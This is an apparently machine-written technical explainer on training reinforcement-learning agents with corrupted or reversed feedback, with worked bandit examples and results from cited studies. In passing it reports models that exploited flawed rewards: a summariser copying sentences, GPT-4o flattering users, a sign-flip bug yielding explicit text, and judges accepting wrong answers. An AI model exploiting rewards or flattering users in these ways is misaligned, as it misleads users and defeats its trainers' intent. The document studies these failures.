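# Correcting corrupted feedback in reinforcement learning by using the values of other actions

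## Learning from feedback that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent or a learner, acts, receives a signal of how well it did, and shifts towards the actions that earned good signals. Researchers have used the method for games, robots and the fine-tuning of large language models. The signal can come from a formula, a sensor, a person pressing a button or a second model acting as judge, and all of these are sometimes wrong. When an agent trains on wrong signals, it gradually shifts towards the wrong actions.

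Most remedies use only the suspect feedback. The learner can follow it anyway, discard it, or reverse it if it seems consistently backwards. But a learner with some experience also has estimates of the values of the other actions it could have taken, and it can use them to temper, reinterpret or replace the feedback on the action it took. No single paper seems to set out this idea, and it has no established name. Its parts appear in work on policy shaping (where a teacher's approval steers the learner's choice of action), noisy and corrupted rewards, bandit problems in which someone tampers with the payoffs, interactive robot learning, and the theory of AI alignment.

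### States, actions and values

At each step the learner is in a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In the maze game Pac-Man, the state includes the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining food, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the learner picks actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

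The action value, written Q(s,a), is the total future reward the learner can expect after taking action a in state s. A learner with good action values needs little else, since it can pick the action with the highest value in each state. A critic is a learned model, often a neural network, that estimates these values. Q-learning, one of the oldest ways to estimate them, nudges the old estimate after every step:

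Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. The bracketed term is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the learner expected.

A bandit is the special case with a single state, where actions give rewards but don't change the state. The update therefore has no term for future rewards, and *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that it moves the estimate for an action towards the reward just received. The standard measure of failure in a bandit is regret, which *A Bandit Framework for Optimal Selection of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) defines as the shortfall against an oracle that always selects the best action.

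All of this takes the reward as given. The true reward is the one the designers intend, and the learner may never see it. Corrupted feedback is any reward or judgement that differs from the true one, by chance or systematically. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, build the gap into their model: the learner receives only a perturbed reward, whose distribution depends on the true one, but the true reward still decides how good its policy is. (A related model, the corrupt reward decision process, lets the corruption depend on the state as well.)

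Feedback can differ from what designers intend even when the people giving it follow their instructions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write summaries that human labellers would prefer. The model ended up copying whole sentences 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other, and labellers preferred its output to human-written reference summaries 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but none to penalise copying, which is an easy way to stay accurate. They may have done their job well, and their judgments were corrupt only relative to what the designers had hoped to teach. For matters of taste, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) concede in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a single true reward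 might not exist.

Trust is the weight a learner gives a feedback source, or its estimate of how often that source is right. Estimating how much trust a source deserves is a separate problem, and misplaced trust can do damage even when the source is informative. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI described this signal as often useful (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*), but said the update's changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

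### What a teacher can communicate

Approval is a cruder signal than a numerical reward, which scores a state and action or a whole stretch of behaviour. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 26 volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one.

Researchers disagree about how the learner should interpret such a key press. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two older systems. TAMER treats human feedback as a sample of the best achievable action value, while COACH treats it as a sample of the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the learner's current policy would get on average. Cederborg and colleagues interpret the press as a direct judgment on the choice of action. They argue that a teacher who supplied action values would have to predict the entire sequence of future rewards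 and estimate their sum, whereas anyone who knows the game can see that walking into a ghost is a mistake.

Advice specifies an action the learner should take. A correction is similar, but starts from something the learner did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to a stretch of behaviour after which the changed version ranks above the original, so every correction contains a comparison between the two.

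A comparison only ranks two behaviours, and comparisons have become the standard input for training language models. The usual model of how a person chooses is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability of preferring behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 as 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), where R₁ and R₂ are their returns. With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability is about 65%; with 0.8 and 0.7, it is about 52%. The formula therefore assumes that even a well-meaning judge often errs, especially when the two returns are close.

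Forms of feedback differ in how much they reveal about the actions the learner did not take. Metz and colleagues classify rewards and approval as evaluative and absolute because they judge one behaviour without explicitly comparing it with others. For example, "left was bad" does not rank up, down and right against each other. Advice to go up ranks that action above the rest. A comparison ranks two options but does not show whether either is good.

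### Ways for feedback to go wrong

Random error makes feedback too high or too low by chance. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judged each attempt from the instruction and the final screenshot, returning 1 if the task seemed complete and 0 otherwise. It sometimes passed failed attempts and rejected successful ones. Training on the raw verdicts still helped, but adjusting the rewards for the model's measured error rates helped more. With the adjustment, success rates were 12.6 percentage points above the original agent's on average, and 5.1 points above those from training on raw verdicts.

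The adjustment treats errors as random, with fixed rates for each operating system whatever the task. This is a simplification, because a judge that misreads one type of dialogue box will probably misread it every time. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with people in a footnote, where they say that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Asking again and averaging the answers removes only the mistakes that do not repeat. For comparisons, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a uniform error rate and lets the probability of a flipped label vary from one pair to the next.

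A constant bias shifts every report by the same amount in the same direction. Cederborg and colleagues note from earlier experiments that people who train software agents give more positive than negative reward, which is at least roughly a bias of this sort. A constant bias doesn't change which policy is best, just as adding 0.1 to each of four numbers doesn't change which is largest. Chen and colleagues give the general condition that multiplying the expected reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

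There are exceptions. If the learner can prolong its task, a small bonus on every step rewards it for doing so. If the teacher comments on only some actions, generous comments make those actions look better than the rest. The human habit also isn't constant, since people tend to stop praising the agent once it appears to have learned the task.

Systematically reversed feedback rewards bad behaviour and penalises good behaviour. This happened by accident in the same 2019 OpenAI project, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while training pushed it towards the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when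 the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found what they called "maximally bad output" when it had finished.

Reversal can also come from data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two reward models, which score answers to provide the reward for training other models. They used 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with labels that favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. Before fine-tuning, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs from fields outside its training data. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, dropped by only about five points, so a routine quality check could easily miss the reversal. The effect was weaker on broad open-ended questions, where the same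 model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. It ranked answers backwards on career advice but almost always correctly on historical figures, so a learner that flipped all of its scores would have corrected the career rankings but introduced errors in the historical ones.

That case overlaps with the last kind of error, which is confined to certain actions or situations. Cederborg and colleagues encountered it with a simulated teacher based on one winning strategy for Pac-Man. The teacher gave negative feedback on departures from that strategy, including moves that also win, but its feedback was correct where only one move would escape a ghost. On one of their boards, this feedback still helped, though clearly less than feedback from human volunteers. Learners averaged 354 points with no teacher, 372 with the simulated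 teacher and 413 with the volunteers. Human feedback may have helped more because people approve of more than one good strategy.

An error in the reward for one setting can affect a model's behaviour in others. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models put goblins and gremlins into their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that the company removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins became more common again.

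### Four actions and three sets of false reports

The damage from false reports is easy to calculate in a small bandit with four actions, A to D, whose true values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. In case 1 only the report on D is false, in case 2 only the report on A is false, and in case 3 every report equals one minus the action's true value.

| | True value | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
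| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Choice of a learner that believes the reports | A | D | B | D |
| True value lost | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Cases 1 and 2 each contain one false number, off by 0.7, but the loss is six times larger in case 1. The loss from overrating a bad action is the whole gap between that action and the best one, while the loss from underrating the best action is only the gap to the runner-up, which is small here because B is nearly as good as A. (If B were worth 0.3, the same error about A would cause a loss of 0.5.) Sumyk and Kosovan see a similar asymmetry in their computer agents: marking a failure as a success reinforces bad behaviour, whereas marking a success as a failure mainly slows learning.

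A few false reports can be enough to mislead the learner. Suppose it starts case 1 with correct estimates and a learning rate of 0.5. Three reports of 0.9 raise its estimate for D from 0.2 to 0.55, then 0.725, then 0.8125, which is higher than its estimate for A. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate then keeps choosing D and receiving the same false report. In case 2 it stops choosing A, so it would not find out if the reports on A later became accurate.

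With more than one state, a single false report can also distort the estimated value of an earlier action, even if the feedback on that action was accurate. For example, suppose the learner must walk down a corridor to reach the four actions, with no reward for walking and a discount factor of 0.9. Entering the corridor is truly worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In case 1, Q-learning estimates 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the update uses the maximum value over the next actions, and that maximum is the false one. A learner that enters the corridor and then picks D actually gets a discounted return of 0.18.

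A learner that suspects its feedback can respond in four ways:

- Obey. It takes the reports at face value and suffers the losses in the table.
- Ignore. With nothing else to go on it picks at random, which earns 0.5 on average and so loses 0.3. That beats obedience in cases 1 and 3 and is worse in case 2.
- Invert. It treats distrusted feedback as its opposite, so that praise counts as blame. Error-rate correction is the more careful relative of inversion: it undoes known or estimated rates of misreporting so that the corrected reward is right on average.
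- Consult other actions. Sharing across actions means using estimates of other actions' values to replace, temper or reinterpret the feedback on one of them. In the form that goes by the name redistribution here, credit or probability taken from the judged action goes to its alternatives.

Sharing requires some sound estimates. In case 1 the learner has three, but it still needs a reason to suspect D and a reason to think that A, B and C are informative about D. In case 3 it has none, unless it learned them before the reports went bad or can get evidence about the true reward that is independent of the suspect feedback, such as an occasional verified audit.

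## Reversing the feedback or undoing its error rate

Inversion and error-rate correction both use only the suspect feedback. They agree when the source is always wrong, but differ in most other cases.

### When reversal works

In case 3 of the four-action bandit, where the learner sees 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, subtracting each reported score from one restores the true values, and the learner picks A. This would also work with forty actions, because the learner reverses each score separately. The reported scores don't have to be on the same scale as the true rewards. If the reported score falls linearly as the true reward rises, changing its sign gives a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged under the condition from Chen and colleagues. A learner that knows its feedback is consistently reversed can therefore learn as much from it as from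 accurate feedback.

Reversal does not help against ordinary random error. If a judge gives the right verdict 60% of the time, its reversed verdicts are right only 40% of the time. A judge that is right half the time is useless either way. When there are only two possible verdicts, reversal helps only if the source is wrong more than half the time. (A policy-shaping learner applies the same threshold to a teacher's approval.)

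Reversal also fails when only some actions have false reports. In case 1, where only the report on D is false, reversing every report gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D. The learner picks C and loses 0.5, compared with 0.6 if it obeys the reports and 0.3 if it chooses at random. In case 2, reversal finds the best action because the false report on A was the lowest of the four and becomes the highest. But the other three actions are in the wrong order, so a learner that couldn't take A would choose D, the worst. Reversing only the false report would fix both cases, if the learner knew which one it was.

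The constant that reversal leaves behind does matter in tasks of variable length. Suppose every step of a game is truly worth 0.6, the game can last ten steps, and a lying teacher again reports one minus the true reward, or 0.4 per step. If the learner only changes the sign, each step appears to have a reward of −0.4, so it ends the game as soon as it can and loses a total reward of about 6. Subtracting the report from one would give the correct 0.6. To reverse feedback safely in such a task, the learner has to know which report corresponds to a true reward of zero.

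Advice is harder to reverse than a score when there are more than two actions. If the only actions are left and right and a liar advises left, the learner should go right. With four actions, a liar who advises up lets the learner rule out only up, which leaves three candidates. A teacher who names a random wrong action each time would let the learner rule out all three wrong actions after an average of 5.5 pieces of advice in the same state, but one who always names the same wrong action would never narrow the choice further.

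The 50% threshold doesn't hold for advice among four actions either. Suppose an adviser names the best action 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. The adviser is wrong 60% of the time, but a learner that follows the advice picks the best action 40% of the time, while one that avoids the advised action and chooses randomly among the rest picks it only 20% of the time.

### Solving for a reward that is right on average

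Error-rate correction covers random error and reversal with one formula. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted it from work on classifiers that learn from mislabelled data. Suppose the true reward is either 1 or 0. Let e₁ be the probability that a true 1 comes out as 0, and e₀ the probability that a true 0 comes out as 1. The learner needs two replacement rewards, x₁ for a report of 1 and x₀ for a report of 0, that average to the truth in both cases:

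(1 − e₁) x₁ + e₁ x₀ = 1

e₀ x₁ + (1 − e₀) x₀ = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 − e₁ − e₀)(x₁ − x₀) = 1. If D stands for 1 − e₁ − e₀, the solution is:

x₁ = (1 − e₀) / D

x₀ = −e₀ / D

The table applies this to sources that err equally often in both directions.

| Error rate | D | Reward for a report of 1 | Reward for a report of 0 | Variance of raw reports | Variance after correction |
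|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 0.24 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no solution | no solution | 0.25 | – |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With an error rate of 0.4, a successful action earns 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, which averages to 1. A failed action earns the same two amounts with the probabilities swapped, which averages to 0. At an error rate of 0.5, the equations have no solution because reports no longer depend on the truth. Above 0.5, D is negative and a report of 0 earns more than a report of 1, so the formula inverts the feedback without a separate rule. At an error rate of 1, the correction simply swaps 0 and 1.

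At an error rate of 0.4, the correction multiplies both the standard deviation of the reports and the gap between good and bad actions by five, so it makes the actions no easier or harder to tell apart. The raw reports were already hard to learn from, since a successful action averaged 0.6 and a failed one 0.4, a gap of only 0.2. The corrected reports have 25 times the variance of the raw ones, and the upper bound that Wang and colleagues prove on the samples a version of Q-learning needs grows by the same factor, 1/D².

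In fact, if D is positive and the error rates are the same for every action, the corrected rewards rank actions exactly as the average raw reports do. A learner with enough data could obey the raw reports in a bandit and still find the best action. Correction can change which policy looks best when:

- the source is wrong so often that D is negative
- the learner can influence how long the task lasts
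- error rates differ between situations, and the learner knows how
- there are more than two possible rewards.

Suppose a sensor should report a reward of 0, 1 or 2 but reports 60% of the 2s as 0. An action worth 2 then gets an average report of 0.8, so it looks worse than an action worth 1. Replacing every report of 2 with a reward of 5 corrects the average, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. In general, Wang and colleagues put the misreporting probabilities into a table called a confusion matrix and solve one equation per reward value to find the replacement rewards.

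The effect of task length shows up in their experiments with CartPole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole. The true reward is 1 for every step, up to 200 steps, and the researchers changed some of these rewards to −1. When they changed 70% of the rewards, the average reported reward was 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per step, so the learner did best by letting the pole fall. Q-learning on the raw reports then scored 56.6 on average, compared with 177.6 after correction with known error rates. At 30%, where the average reported reward is still positive, the scores were closer, at 134.9 and 149.3.

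Error rates are rarely known. Wang and colleagues estimate them by collecting repeated reports on the same state and action, taking the most common report as the truth and counting how often the others differ from it. The method requires a true reward that doesn't vary, and it should fail if most reports are false. Surprisingly, then, estimated rates still gave a score of 172.1 in CartPole at a noise rate of 0.7.

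They also tested the method on five Atari games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. With 30% noise and estimated error rates, correction raised the combined score by 80.8%. About 70% of that gain came from one game, Carnival, while the score in Seaquest fell from 408.7 to 262.4. With only three training runs per game, it is hard to know how reliable the average is.

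### Learning the pattern of errors

A correction based on a confusion matrix replaces every report of 0 with the same value, whatever the state or action. Chen and colleagues propose a distributional reward critic that takes both into account. The range of rewards is divided into intervals, and a neural network is trained to predict how likely a report is to fall into each one, given the state, the action and the next state. The learner then shifts each reported reward to the interval with the highest predicted probability. If half of the reports on an action are correct and the rest scatter widely, the most likely interval is still the correct one, even when the average report is far from the true reward.

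Chen and colleagues tested this on four simulated robot tasks, randomly moving between 10% and 70% of rewards into other intervals. The critic's return was the best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best rival method. That version was given the number of intervals in advance, but a second version that inferred it also met this standard in 44 settings.

Part of the success depended on the loss used to train the network. Good rewards are rare early in training, and a network trained with a standard classification loss tended to assign them to the common, low intervals. Penalising predictions more heavily the further they were from the correct interval raised the average return on HalfCheetah, a running task, from 851.5 to 2,127.3.

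Wang and colleagues' correction did worse than uncorrected PPO on two of the four tasks, even though it was given the true error rates. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the correction can't use the state and action to remove more of the noise, and because its performance depends heavily on a scaling setting.

The critic can also fail, because it relies on the true interval being the most common one. In case 1 every report on D is 0.9, so the network would learn 0.9 as D's reward. It could do better only if accurate reports on similar states and actions influenced its prediction for D.

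### Noisy judges of computer tasks and mathematics

The computer-use agents described earlier learned from rewards corrected with the two-value formula. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the judge's error rates, using labels of true success that the agents never saw. They then trained either one agent for all three operating systems or a separate agent for each.

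| Success rate | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Correction helped in every comparison, but the pattern is odd. A separate agent faces one fixed pair of error rates, so the correction only stretches and shifts its rewards and shouldn't change which behaviour looks best. A shared agent faces different error rates on each system, so there correction could matter more. Yet the average gain was 5.1 points for separate agents and only 1.6 for the shared one. The larger gain may come from the way PPO responds to rewards of a different size, which Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge can affect training. It may also be chance, since they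 give each success rate as a single figure without a margin of error. (They also write in their conclusion that raw verdicts slightly reduced performance on the Linux benchmark, but their own results have it rising by at least ten points.)

Language models that learn mathematics have a similar problem. A program usually checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that expects 1/3 and rejects 12/36. It cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Language models acting as judges tend to make the opposite mistake. In research the paper cites, some accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers when the solution began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

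Cai and colleagues test two corrections. The "backward" correction is the two-value formula, which needs both error rates and becomes unstable when D is close to zero. The "forward" correction leaves the reward unchanged and modifies the training update. In policy-gradient methods, the learner samples an answer, computes the parameter change that would make that answer more likely, and multiplies that change by a weight, usually based on the reward. The forward correction sets this weight to f for an accepted answer and f − 1 for a rejected one, where f is the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. If f is 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8.

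A correct answer is accepted with probability 1 − f, so its average weight is (1 − f)f + f(f − 1) = 0. If g is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, a wrong answer has an average weight of gf + (1 − g)(f − 1) = −(1 − f − g), or −D. On average, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and has no direct effect on correct ones, which become more likely because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one. As long as D is positive, g affects only the size of the average step, so the learner doesn't have to know it. With a checker that is wrong most of the time, D is negative and the forward correction would reinforce wrong answers, whereas the backward correction would reverse the verdicts if it had the right error rates.

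The forward weights are the raw rewards of 1 and 0 minus a constant, 1 − f, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of a policy-gradient update. With fixed error rates, the raw rewards therefore already point training in the right direction on average. The practical difference comes from normalisation. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and normalises their rewards by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and so do corrected rewards of 3, 3, −2 and −2. Because this step would cancel the correction, Cai and colleagues insert their corrected values after it.

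Skipping normalisation could help on its own. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers and the checker accepts one of them. Normalisation gives the accepted answer a weight of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so the false acceptance has the largest effect of any single answer. The forward weights above give the accepted answer 0.2 and each rejected answer −0.8. Some of the improvement over standard GRPO may therefore come from skipping normalisation rather than from knowing the error rates.

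In the main experiment, a rule-based checker assigned the rewards, and a small language model rechecked a random sample of the answers the checker had rejected. Cai and colleagues used the results to estimate f during training. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Checker only | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
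|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the checker alone. Using appeals to overturn individual rejections gave worse results than the checker alone for three of the four models, perhaps because the second judge wrongly accepted some answers. The same appeals helped when used only to estimate an error rate.

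Both corrections assume fixed error rates, but they also worked when Cai and colleagues varied the rates. The simulated checker rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in unusual ones, and it always gave the same verdict on the same answer. Uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. In a separate test with wrong estimates of the error rates, the backward correction performed worse when the estimates were too high, while the forward correction was barely affected.

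### Deciding which teachers to reverse

When a learner has several teachers, it can try to work out from their disagreements which ones to reverse. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose a method for this called TriTrust-PBRL. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers the reward from comparisons.) Each teacher has a trust value α, which can be negative. The probability that the teacher prefers behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 is:

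1 / (1 + exp(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

With a trust of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and returns of 0.8 and 0.2 again give a probability of about 65%. A trust of 0 gives 50%, and a trust of −1 gives about 35%. When trust is negative, the learner treats the teacher's preference for one behaviour as evidence for the other.

The learner adjusts the rewards and the trust values together to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. For a single comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to trust is (p − y)(R₁ − R₂), where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the teacher preferred behaviour 1 and 0 otherwise. Training moves trust against the gradient.

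Suppose trust starts at 0 and the return of behaviour 1 is 0.6 higher than that of behaviour 2. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers behaviour 1 is then 0.5. If the teacher prefers behaviour 1, the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.3, so trust rises. If the teacher prefers behaviour 2, the gradient is 0.3 and trust becomes negative. If the teacher answers at random, these updates cancel out on average when trust is 0, and move it back towards 0 on average when it isn't.

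But the gradient measures agreement with the rewards learned so far, which may be wrong. The formula depends only on trust multiplied by the difference in returns, so reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. The same preferences could come from three honest teachers and one liar, or from three liars and one honest teacher whose true reward is the exact opposite. More comparisons from the same teachers can't settle which it is, and the two readings lead to opposite policies. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this sign is the only ambiguity that matters if the teachers' comparisons overlap enough and the largest trust value has a fixed size. (Their experiments use separate comparisons for each teacher, so the proof doesn't cover them.)

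TriTrust-PBRL resolves the ambiguity in favour of the majority. All teachers start with equal trust and the reward model starts at zero for every behaviour, so the first update moves the rewards towards the majority's preferences. Teachers who agree with those rewards gain trust, and teachers who consistently disagree end up with negative trust. Hosseini and colleagues compared this zero start with large random starting values in 200 runs for each mix of teachers. The table shows how often the learned reward had the right sign.

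| Teachers | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 honest, 1 liar | 100% | 36% |
| 1 honest, 3 liars | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten teachers, the method found the right sign about 99% of the time when honest teachers outnumbered liars. With equal numbers of each, its success was close to chance, and when liars outnumbered honest teachers, it learned the reversed reward. Teachers who answered at random had little effect, so a "reliable majority" here only requires honest teachers to outnumber liars, even if they make up less than half of all teachers.

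For the learner to reverse a liar's feedback, the liar also had to be consistent. With three honest teachers and a fourth who reversed half of their preferences, the learner's trust in the fourth was close to zero. When the fourth reversed only a quarter, that trust was slightly positive. In both cases the learned reward still had the right sign, but the learner discounted the unreliable teacher's feedback instead of reversing it.

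Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with four simulated teachers, one of whom always lied. On Sweep-Into, a robot-arm task, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about 100% for a learner given the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all teachers as equally reliable, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate. On the running task Cheetah-Run, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the best of the other preference-based methods scored about 570. The comparison somewhat favours TriTrust-PBRL, because RIME was designed to handle individual bad labels, not a teacher who always lies.

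A liar can be more useful than a teacher who answers at random. On the walking task Walker-Walk, with 500 comparisons, the learner scored 533 with two honest teachers, two random ones and a liar, but 263 when a third random teacher replaced the liar. The learner did better with the liar in three of four such pairings, though the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried an error-rate version of the same idea, in which the learner estimates how often each teacher reports the opposite of their real preference. In principle, this version can represent honest, random and lying teachers equally well. On Walker-Walk, it learned more slowly than signed trust, levelled off at around 850 and later dropped to about 700, while signed trust held at roughly 950.

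Neither version would solve the original four-action problem. With only one teacher, TriTrust-PBRL has no majority to rely on, so in case 3 it would start by trusting the liar and keep trusting it. In case 1 the teacher is right about three actions and wrong about D, but a single trust value applies to all four reports. Lowering it would weaken the accurate reports along with the false one, and making it negative would reverse them all.

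## Replacing distrusted feedback with other actions' values

To get case 1 right, the learner has to distrust the report on D but keep believing the reports on A, B and C. Suppose it can, perhaps because an audit found that high reports on D are often false. It can then estimate D's value partly from the other three actions:

corrected value = trust × own report + (1 − trust) × average of the other actions' values

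Trust is between 0 and 1. The average can be weighted, for example towards the actions most similar to the suspect one. The other values can be raw reports or a critic's estimates, which have errors of their own.

No published method appears to use exactly this rule against corrupted feedback. The closest match is in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), which is about estimating one policy's performance from data that another policy collected. Its method moves each action's predicted reward towards the average over all actions in the same situation, and further when the predictions are noisier.

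### Correcting one suspect action

In case 1 the reports on A, B and C are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.6. A learner with no trust in D's report of 0.9 values D at 0.6 and picks A. Partial distrust can also be enough, because with trust t, D's corrected value is 0.6 + 0.3t, which is below A's 0.8 when t is less than 2/3. The corrected value is still far from D's true value of 0.2, but the learner only needs to value D below A to avoid picking it.

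In case 2, the false report is the 0.1 for A, and the other three actions average 0.4. A's corrected value is therefore between 0.1 and 0.4, so the learner still picks B, whose value is 0.7.

Different weights would not help, because a weighted average of B, C and D can't exceed the largest of their values, 0.7. The corrected value lies between that average and A's reported value, which is lower still. The rule can therefore demote an overrated action, but it can't promote an underrated one above the best of the others. To rank A first, the learner would have to extrapolate beyond the values it is averaging or get new evidence about A.

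This limit is less serious because the rule fixes the mistake with the larger loss. Obeying the false reports lost 0.6 in case 1 but only 0.1 in case 2. The rule can also cause the smaller mistake. If D were truly worth 0.9, replacing its report with 0.6 would make the learner pick A and lose 0.1. The loss is much larger when one action is far better than the rest, such as the only move that escapes a ghost in Pac-Man. If that move is worth 0.9 and the others 0.1, distrusting an accurate report on it loses 0.8.

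Raising A's value from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't affect a learner that always picks the action with the highest value, but it makes a learner that explores try A more often. For example, if the learner picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(value / 0.2), it tries A about 15% of the time instead of 4%. The extra attempts are useful only if some later evidence about A is accurate.

If several actions are suspect, the learner should leave all of them out of the average. Suppose A and B have values of 0.8 and 0.7, and the suspect actions C and D both have reported values of 0.9. If the learner includes C when it replaces D's value, the average is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.8, so D ties with A. Leaving C out lowers the average to 0.75, so A has the highest value.

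### Correcting every action at once

A learner that doesn't know which reports are false might apply the same trust to all of them. Let r be the report on one action, K the number of actions and S the sum of all K reports. With a plain average of the others, the corrected value is:

t r + (1 − t)(S − r) / (K − 1) = r (tK − 1) / (K − 1) + (1 − t) S / (K − 1)

The last term is the same for every action, so the ranking depends only on the sign of tK − 1. If trust is above 1/K, the ranking doesn't change. If trust is exactly 1/K, every action gets the same value. Below 1/K the ranking reverses, because each report then counts less toward its own action's value than toward any other action's.

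The table shows the corrected values with four actions and zero trust in every report.

| | True value | Accurate reports | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Learner's choice | A | D | C | A | A |
| True value lost | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

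Inverting the reports would lead to the same choices. The learner chooses correctly in case 3, where every report is reversed, but picks the worst action when the feedback is accurate. Consulting the other actions in this way adds no information, since the corrected values are the original reports, flipped and compressed.

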